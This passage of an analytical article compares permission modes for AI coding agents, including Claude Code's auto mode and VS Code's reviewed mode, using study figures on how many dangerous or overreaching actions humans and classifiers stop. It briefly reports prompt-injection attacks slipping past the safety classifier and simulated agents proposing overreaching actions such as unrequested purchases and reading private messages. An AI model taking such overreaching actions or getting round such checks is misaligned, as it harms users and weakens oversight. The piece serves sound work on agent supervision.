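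A harder objection to answer is that the testers lacked a user's main advantage over a classifier, which is knowing what the user wants done. Someone doing an assigned task in an unfamiliar project has less to compare a command with. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are dangerous only because they differ from what the user intended. The classifier missed a larger share of such actions, 17%, in Anthropic's earlier sample.

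The study measured only how many dangerous commands each reviewer stopped, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode probably didn't get its score that way, since its classifier rarely blocked harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier tests. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers rejected.

Willison, a software developer who wrote about the announcement on his blog, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Deliberate attacks are harder to assess with a fixed set of commands, because attackers can adapt. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, the classifier at first missed 12% of them. After Anthropic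 strengthened it, partly in response to those attacks, it missed 7%.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans are easier to judge than shell commands, and users see fewer of them. But users often reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm graded 7 or above includes deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action at that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

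These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. If the system had flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, auto mode would have had slightly more harmful sessions (0.72 per 1,000, against 0.63 for manual mode). Users may also have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic gave no figure for bypass mode, which is needed to judge a hurdle placed before that mode.

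### An independent comparison on everyday tasks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of supervising an agent. The 113 participants, who all worked outside the software industry, supervised a simulated day of email, travel and banking tasks. The agent proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

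| How participants supervised | Participants | Overreaching actions stopped | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Answering prompts that a reviewing model passed on | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Writing policies in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the policies |

The reviewing model could approve an action or pass it to the participant, but it couldn't block one. It passed 10 actions to participants, including all seven that overreached, so people made the final decision on those seven. This setup resembles VS Code's Assisted permissions more than Claude Code's auto mode, where the classifier can block actions. If Yan's model had blocked those 10 actions instead, it would have stopped all seven that overreached but also three that the task required.

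With the reviewing model, participants saw 44% fewer prompts but were no stricter about the rest. They stopped slightly fewer overreaching actions than people who approved everything, though a difference that small could easily be chance in groups of this size. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for people to get tired, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit over a long working day.

The policies covered four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 policies, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. At those prompts, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the policy group,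 participants explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" policy. Seventeen of the 35 participants approved at least one action that they had earlier said the agent should never take.

Yan can't explain why this group approved more. People may have felt protected by the policies they had set, or they may have approved more because the prompts excluded anything they had ruled out with "never". The share of overreaching actions stopped was 20 percentage points lower with the policies than with individual approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The 14.5-point gap between the policies and the reviewing model was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

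These participants set only 10 of their 140 policies to "allow", whereas broad allow rules are common among Claude Code users. One likely reason is that Yan's participants wrote their policies before the agent's first action, while developers usually write allow rules after prompts have interrupted them many times. Asking people to set limits at the start might therefore produce stricter rules, but Yan's results suggest that many would still approve the same actions later.

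In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve each action stopped about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Even the Anthropic testers who had seen few prompts stopped only about 17%, so fatigue can't explain most of the gap. Yan's participants only had to supervise, their prompts described each action in everyday language, and more than a third of the actions overreached. Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous shell command while working on something else, which is closer to a developer's situation. The two studies also measured different things, because a participant who approved a lounge pass may have wanted it, not failed to pay attention. Similarly, almost everyone in Yan's study let the agent call the airport.

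### Which mode is easier to reach

If a reviewed mode is safer than the other substitutes, a vendor can protect users better by making that mode easier to choose than bypass mode. Claude Code does this, but in VS Code both modes take about the same effort to choose.

| Product | To use the model-reviewed mode | To use bypass mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most new sessions start in it, and switching to it needs no confirmation | The user must enable it at launch and accept a warning the first time |
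| VS Code | The user selects it from a menu and accepts a warning the first time | The user selects it from the same menu and accepts a warning the first time |

Claude Code also offers auto mode inside the permission prompts for shell commands, so a user who is tired of prompts can switch to it without restarting. When Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview, users of the terminal version had to enable it with a launch option too.

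VS Code shows one warning before a user can turn on either Assisted permissions, where a model reviews actions, or Allow all, which has no reviewer. Allow all removes more prompts, so a user who cared only about effort would choose it, even though it is riskier. Showing a warning for each mode may also suggest that they are similarly dangerous. Microsoft warns about both because the reviewing model can make mistakes, and a user who doesn't know this may rely on it too much. Assisted permissions isn't available in sessions that use VS Code's older Local harness, so a user whom the warning deters from Allow all has no reviewed mode to use instead.

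In Claude Code, auto mode, the reviewed mode, loses some of its advantage over bypass mode once someone has enabled bypass mode at launch. The keyboard shortcut that cycles through the modes then reaches bypass before auto. After Claude presents a plan, the option that would normally approve it and start auto mode starts bypass mode instead. Someone who enabled bypass mode for occasional use therefore keeps finding it easier to choose than auto mode.

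### Where the users of a reviewed mode come from

A reviewed mode that is easy to turn on can attract people who would otherwise have used bypass mode, and Anthropic presented auto mode at launch as an alternative for them. Such a mode can also attract people who would have stayed in Manual mode and read their prompts. The overall effect on safety depends on how many users come from each group and how carefully they supervised the agent before.

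To extend the earlier example, suppose that each user loses 10 hours a year to accidents in bypass mode and 4 in auto mode. Of 100 users, 10 move from bypass mode to auto mode, which saves 60 hours, and 60 move from Manual mode. If those 60 had been clicking through their prompts and losing 6 hours each, their move saves another 120 hours. If they had been reading carefully and losing 2 hours each, their move adds 120 hours of losses, and the total for both groups rises by 60. If they had been losing 3 hours each, the total stays the same.

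Anthropic's tester study suggests that most people are closer to the careless case. But besides answering prompts for the user, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the user has fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at Gusto, work that used to stall while the agent waited for access to a folder now runs uninterrupted, and some jobs run with nobody watching. Some of those pauses may have been useless, but they were also times when a person looked at what the agent was doing.

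People may also give the agent more work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The most productive developers may have adopted the mode first, but if auto mode caused the increase, the risk per pull request would have to fall by 20% to keep the total risk the same.

The change of default in August 2026 probably moved far more people out of Manual mode than out of bypass mode. People who had never chosen a mode moved from Manual to auto, but those who had made bypass mode their default kept it unless they agreed to switch. Anyone who types the bypass option at launch also still gets bypass mode, because that option overrides every default.

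The change increased supervision for some of those Manual users. If they had a rule allowing every Python command, the classifier now reviews commands that previously ran unchecked. For users who had no broad rules and read their prompts, the change replaced their own careful review with a classifier that Anthropic considers arguably worse. The default could also gradually reduce bypass use, because new users who see few prompts have less reason to look for a way to remove them.

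Anthropic does not appear to have published figures on the use of each mode since August, so we don't know which effect was larger. A lower share of sessions in bypass mode wouldn't be enough to tell, because it wouldn't measure the effect on people who left Manual mode. Anthropic would need to group users by the mode and allow rules they had before August, then compare how often each group had serious accidents before and after the change. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team subscribers.
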